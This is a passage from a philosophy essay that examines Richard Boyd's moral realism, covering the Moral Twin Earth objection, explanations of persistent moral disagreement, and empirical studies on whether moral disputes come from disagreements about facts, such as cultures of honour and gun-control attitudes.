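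If people on the two planets never agree, then at most one group is approaching the truth about goodness, and something must be preventing the other from doing so. Väyrynen considers three possibilities. The word might play a different role in the second group's lives, their first beliefs might have been too false to build on, or their methods might be unreliable on this subject. In each case, he argues, it is no longer obvious that their word means "good". If their methods are reliable about something else, for instance, they may be studying that instead. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that both groups use equally good methods equally well. Väyrynen argues that, on Boyd's theory, the groups cannot be alike in all three respects and still disagree forever.

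Perhaps people on both planets could improve their judgements about the many acts on which their theories agree, while still disagreeing about the rest. Väyrynen replies that people also have beliefs about what would be right if things were different. People on both planets might approve of an operation that saved a patient who had consented to it. But people on Earth may think it would have been right even without her consent, and Twin Earthlings may deny this. People on at least one planet will keep making mistakes of this kind, so the two planets will still never agree.

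Väyrynen is right that, on Boyd's theory, a group's present use of a word does not settle what the word refers to. His reply is less effective against anyone with a firm intuition that people on the two planets would still be having a moral argument after a million years of careful thought. Horgan and Timmons have this intuition, and in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* they defend it against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk it. Väyrynen also allows that if people on the two planets developed incompatible ways of achieving human flourishing, "good" might refer partly to each. That is close to the discovery that Boyd said would refute him.

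The other reply questions whether people must mean the same thing in order to disagree. Horgan and Timmons infer a shared meaning from a real disagreement, and Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, examine how common this inference is in metaethics. The inference can fail. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. A scientist who says that Pluto is not a planet, using the new definition, does not contradict a colleague who says that it is, using the old one. But they can still disagree about which definition astronomers should use. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings might likewise be disagreeing about which of two properties to live by.

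This would let Boyd accept that people on the two planets mean different things and still have something to argue about. But he also needs moral reformers to have corrected people's beliefs about goodness, and they would not have done so if they had only persuaded people to use "good" for something new. Similarly, when astronomers changed the definition of "planet", they did not discover that earlier astronomers had been wrong about Pluto.

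Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, offers another way to explain how people on the two planets can share a subject. He agrees that moral words refer to kinds of thing, but thinks that we use moral theory, not science, to work out which things are of the same moral kind. Acts on the two planets that look very different to a scientist could then belong to one moral kind. Boyd could not simply adopt this idea, because he wants to identify goodness by the same sort of inquiry that identified water.

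### Why people who share a subject go on disagreeing

Hard scientific questions usually get answered eventually, while some moral disputes seem permanent. Boyd thinks this contrast is unfair because it compares ethics with physics. He considers moral inquiry a kind of social inquiry, and social scientists also have many long disputes. For example, economists have argued for decades about how many jobs a higher minimum wage destroys, and two voters who both want to help the poor may disagree about a minimum wage for just as long.

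Powerful people also distort moral opinion to suit themselves. Boyd's example is the divine right of kings, the doctrine that kings receive their authority from God and that subjects may not resist them. He takes the example from an objection often attributed to Marx. According to that objection, the welfare of kings and aristocrats, not of people generally, regulated how people in the sixteenth century talked about rights, so moral words do not refer to human well-being.

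Boyd accepts this account of where the doctrine came from. But he argues that the doctrine would have been useless to kings if talk of rights had not usually had some connection with ordinary people's needs. In the same way, a forged banknote is useful only because real ones can buy things. James VI of Scotland, the doctrine's best-known royal defender, supports Boyd's claim. He wrote in 1598 that a king must care for his subjects as a father cares for the feeding, education and good conduct of his children.

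The argument explains how a false moral claim could be about the same thing as a true one, but it does not quite answer the objection. Boyd's theory requires that using a word gives people access to one thing and not others. If kings' interests and their subjects' needs both influenced how people used "right", he has to show that the needs had the larger influence over time. Subjects did eventually use the language of rights against kings, which is some evidence that their needs had the larger influence.

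Communities also learn different things because they have different experiences. In 1670, William Temple's Dutch neighbours saw several religions living in peace every day, while a Spaniard had never lived in a country where this happened. Boyd adds that two traditions may start out right about different things, and that different interests may then distort them. He therefore expects some disputes that nobody can settle using only the beliefs and methods both traditions accept at the time. The question may still have an answer. People in either tradition might reach it later, or people in a broader tradition might reach it by combining what both have learned.

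This lets him reject the common charge that moral realists must look down on people in other societies. Boyd blames logical positivists for a similar habit in the history of science. They tended to assume that anyone who studied the same world as modern scientists could have settled questions by modern methods, so earlier people who failed to do so looked irrational. A realist who thinks that methods depend on accepted theories will not assume this. A physician in 1650 and one today could agree about what a fever is but share no method for settling its cause. Boyd thinks relativists are less critical than realists, because if a society's moral standards are correct by convention, nobody can say that its present standards, including its prejudices about foreigners, are mistaken.

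Finally, some moral questions may have no definite answer, because a cluster has borderline cases. Boyd expects this in a few real cases and in many of the imaginary ones that philosophers discuss. He thinks the major moral theories all make the mistake of trying to answer every question. When they give opposite answers about a strange case, they may all be wrong because the case has no definite answer.

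A realist could excuse her failure to settle any dispute by calling it indeterminate. Boyd's theory limits this excuse because it predicts that indeterminate questions will arise where human goods conflict, as when one housing policy is better for health and another for independence. Disputes about whether foreigners' needs count for less than those of fellow citizens are not of this kind, so he can't explain them as indeterminate.

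### Two arguments from diversity

The argument that moral disagreement counts against moral truth is ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* quotes the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people call the same thing good and bad and inferred that nothing is good or bad by nature. In the addendum to his essay, Boyd says that modern philosophers conflate two arguments of this kind.

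To answer what he calls the external argument, the realist must explain why people have held the full range of moral views they have, including those that nobody now takes seriously. For this she needs an account of how people learn about goodness and why they so often get it wrong.

Both accounts rely on a theory of what goodness is, so a critic may say that they assume their conclusion. If Boyd explains moral knowledge by saying that people observe one another's needs, he takes for granted that goodness consists in meeting needs and does not depend on opinion. He answers that we should compare whole philosophical packages rather than judge one part alone, and he gives the same answer when critics accuse scientific realists of relying on atomic theory.

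The internal argument tries to defeat the realist by her own standards. If five competent doctors give a patient five different diagnoses, the patient should not be confident in any of them. Similarly, utilitarians, Kantians and others all have serious arguments, so a realist should not be confident in any one moral theory, and therefore should not rely on one to explain how people learn about goodness. Only theories that are plausible by the best current standards matter here, just as a sixth diagnosis from an astrologer would not make the patient any less confident.

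Boyd answers that the realist can compare what all the plausible moral theories imply about when people have judged well or badly, so she need not choose one. In the table's constructed example, the utilitarian counts only happiness, and the Kantian holds that nobody may use a person merely as a means.

| Judgement | What lay behind it | Boyd's theory | Utilitarian | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
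| A mill owner decides that fourteen-hour days do children no harm | He profits from their work and has not asked a doctor | Judged badly | Judged badly | Judged badly |
| Villagers drive out an old woman for making their cattle ill by witchcraft | They do not know what causes cattle disease | Judged badly | Judged badly | Judged badly |
| A woman decides that her neighbour is mistreating his wife | She has seen the bruises and talked to the wife | Judged well | Judged well | Judged well |
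| A surgeon decides that he may not secretly kill one patient to save five | The idea horrifies him | Perhaps no definite answer | Judged badly | Judged well |

Suppose a realist gives each of the three theories a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right, and leaves a 10 per cent chance that none is. She should not be confident in any of them. But all three imply that the mill owner judged badly, so she can be at least 90 per cent sure that he did. She can say the same about the villagers and the woman next door. If most real cases are like these, she can explain much moral knowledge and error without deciding which theory is true.

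Boyd thinks this also answers the objection that his defence of realism depends on his own moral theory, since defenders of any other plausible theory could give a similar account of how people learn and make mistakes. He therefore thinks that philosophers who have not chosen a moral theory also have reason to be realists.

This is a good reply to the internal argument, which claims that the realist's position fails by her own standards. It will not move someone who puts the probability that no moral theory is true well above 10 per cent. The theories also agree less than they seem to. A Kantian might say that the woman next door judged well because she knew by reason that nobody may treat a wife like that, and that the bruises showed her only what had happened. So the theories can agree that people judged well but disagree about how they knew, and Boyd needs them to give fairly similar accounts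 of both. A constructivist could also fill in the first three rows exactly as the others do, so the table is consistent with realism but gives no reason to prefer it.

Boyd goes further and claims that the theories agree so often because the non-moral facts, together with ordinary standards of moral argument, settle nearly every real case. He also claims that philosophers who disagree about which general theory is right do so because they disagree about non-moral matters. This is hard to believe, because the followers of Bentham and Moore in the town that closed its concert hall could agree about every effect of closing it and still disagree about whether pleasure is all that matters.

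### Do moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts?

Boyd's claim about ordinary cases is more plausible, partly because he takes a broad view of non-moral facts. He includes facts about human nature, how societies and economies work, and whether there are any gods and what they are like. On this view, Aquinas and a modern liberal disagree about executing heretics largely because they disagree about souls. Boyd also says that a careful reconstruction would trace nearly all moral quarrels to the facts, though he does not say they always start there. He says agreement about the facts would end almost all disagreement on the moral questions of ordinary life.

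Horgan and Timmons describe a dispute that seems not to fit Boyd's account. Putnam thought the state should pay for schools and welfare. His colleague Robert Nozick thought it had no right to, even if charity failed and poor children grew up unable to read. Nozick agreed that this would be very bad, but denied that it would justify taxing people to prevent it. Both men were well informed and had thought hard about the question, and Horgan and Timmons consider it very unlikely that further reflection would have brought them together.

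Nozick had already changed his view in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he wrote that his earlier position now seemed seriously inadequate, partly because it ignored how much it matters to people to express their concern for one another through shared institutions. He had not learned anything new about schools. Boyd could say that Nozick had learned something about what people need, but it is just as natural to say that he had come to care more about those needs.

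Most people seem to think new facts would not change their minds. In a 1983 study, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked 500 Californians about the death penalty. Most on each side said they would keep their opinion even if they turned out to be wrong about whether executions deter murder. But people often predict their own reactions badly, so a better test is to give them the facts and see whether they change their minds.

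In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025), Stagnaro and Amsalem tested whether learning facts would moderate people's opinions on gun control. They randomly assigned 1,011 Americans to study either neutral material or a large set of facts, some favouring gun control and some counting against it, with a small payment for learning them. People who studied the gun control facts learned those that went against their views as well as those that supported them, and their opinions became more moderate. The effect was still visible a month later.

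These results support Boyd only slightly. Two people who become more moderate may still disagree, and gun control is a favourable subject for him because people on both sides want fewer deaths. Facts are also not always what makes people listen. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Kubin and colleagues had 1,565 Americans read about a political opponent who defended a view on guns with either a statistic or a personal experience. On average, participants rated their respect for the opponent at 4.28 if he cited a statistic and 4.71 if he described an experience. The experience of being shot is also evidence, of a kind that Boyd thinks sympathy helps us understand.

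Jonathan Haidt and others explain moral disagreement between American liberals and conservatives by arguing that conservatives care about values such as loyalty and purity that matter less to liberals. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues argue from twelve studies that everyone judges acts by how harmful they seem, but that people make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives think vulnerability is more evenly spread. These assumptions predicted moral judgements, usually better than Haidt's values did. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), changing these assumptions experimentally also affected people's moral judgements.

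The researcher Daniela Goya-Tocchetto concludes in the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". Boyd would predict almost the same. But the researchers define vulnerability partly as how easily someone can be a victim of mistreatment, and "mistreatment" is a moral word. Two neighbours might agree about how often strangers insult police officers and how often the government deports immigrants, but disagree about which is mistreatment. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics*, an earlier version with eight studies, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues also say that all their participants lived in the United States and that most of their samples were not representative of the country.

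*Why They Disagree* (2025) finds a similar result in three debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, mostly between experts. It classifies the points where opposing arguments diverge as factual, causal or evaluative. The speakers disagreed more about how the world works and what will happen than about particular facts, and values were not the largest source of disagreement in any of the debates. Speakers often leave their values unstated, but the researchers' method tries to recover unstated premises. Boyd would count questions about causes as non-moral, so this result also supports him, although people who argue about how to avoid a disaster usually already agree that it would be bad.

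All this evidence is harder to interpret if moral disagreement can itself produce disagreement about facts. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports an experiment about joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement between countries mostly around the Pacific. Some people read an economic argument for or against joining, some read the same argument together with a stance on abortion, and some read nothing. People who disagreed with the stance on abortion found the economic argument much less persuasive, whether it was for or against joining. If a survey found that moral and factual disagreements went together, we could not tell from that alone which had caused the other.

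Factual and moral disagreements can also be hard to separate. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* gives the example of the claim that the Covid-19 lockdowns were an overreaction. This sounds factual, but people may accept or reject it because of how they weigh freedom against public health. Even complete figures for deaths and lost schooling might not settle whether it is true.

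John Doris and Alexandra Plakias make the most direct attack on Boyd's claim in "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008). They agree that a realist can explain away disagreements that come from ignorance, self-interest or bad reasoning. So they looked for a disagreement with none of these causes, and thought they had found one in the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on cultures of honour.

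Nisbett and Cohen wanted to know why white men in the American South killed one another in arguments more often than white men in the North. They suggested that many southerners descended from herders, who could lose all their wealth to thieves in a night. Where there was little law, a herder protected his animals by showing that he would answer any insult with violence. To test whether southerners still reacted differently, Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues had an accomplice bump into male students in a corridor at the University of Michigan and insult them. Of the northerners, 65 per cent seemed more amused than angry, compared with 15 per cent of the southerners. In a second experiment, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in southerners after the insult and by 33 per cent in northerners.

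Cohen and Nisbett also wrote to employers across the country in the name of a job applicant who admitted to killing a man. The victim had slept with the applicant's fiancée and boasted about it in a bar. Employers in the South and West sent more sympathetic replies than those in the North. Doris and Plakias saw no sign that northerners and southerners disagreed about the facts, that the employers had anything to gain, or that southerners reasoned worse. They tentatively concluded that some moral disagreements would survive even if everyone were informed, impartial and rational.

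The students in the corridor may show less than this, since a man can lose his temper and still think he was wrong to. The employers' letters are better evidence because they contain something like a moral judgment. Boyd could explain the letters by southerners' experience. If quick retaliation really did protect families where there were no courts, southerners learned something true about those conditions and kept the rule after courts arrived. They would then be wrong about whether the rule still protects anyone, which is a question of fact.

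Demetriou challenges this explanation in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014). He argues that honour governs competition for prestige and is not a way of deterring thieves. He thinks the norms of honour therefore differ from liberal ones more deeply than Doris and Plakias supposed. But he takes this to support pluralism, the view that there is more than one sound set of moral norms, rather than the conclusion that there are no moral truths, because the principles of honour are persuasive in some settings. For instance, few people admire a boxing champion who fights only weak opponents. Boyd can accept this if honour has a place among other human goods, as it does in sport. But if a whole society could organise itself stably around honour while sacrificing safety and equality to a degree we would find unacceptable, that would be a step towards the case Boyd said would refute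 him.

Doris and Plakias also discuss an example from Richard Brandt, who lived among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that they soon died, and the adults did not object. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death. He found no such belief, and concluded that the Hopi simply had a different attitude to animals. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has replied that an outsider can hardly be sure of having found every relevant belief.

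If Brandt was right, Boyd's theory gives little help to either side, since it defines goodness by human needs and leaves out those of birds. Someone who thinks the children's game was cruel disagrees with the Hopi about whose suffering matters, and two people can know everything about how birds feel and still disagree about that. The planters of Guadeloupe disagreed in the same way with the people they enslaved, to the extent that the planters knew how much those people suffered and did not think it important.
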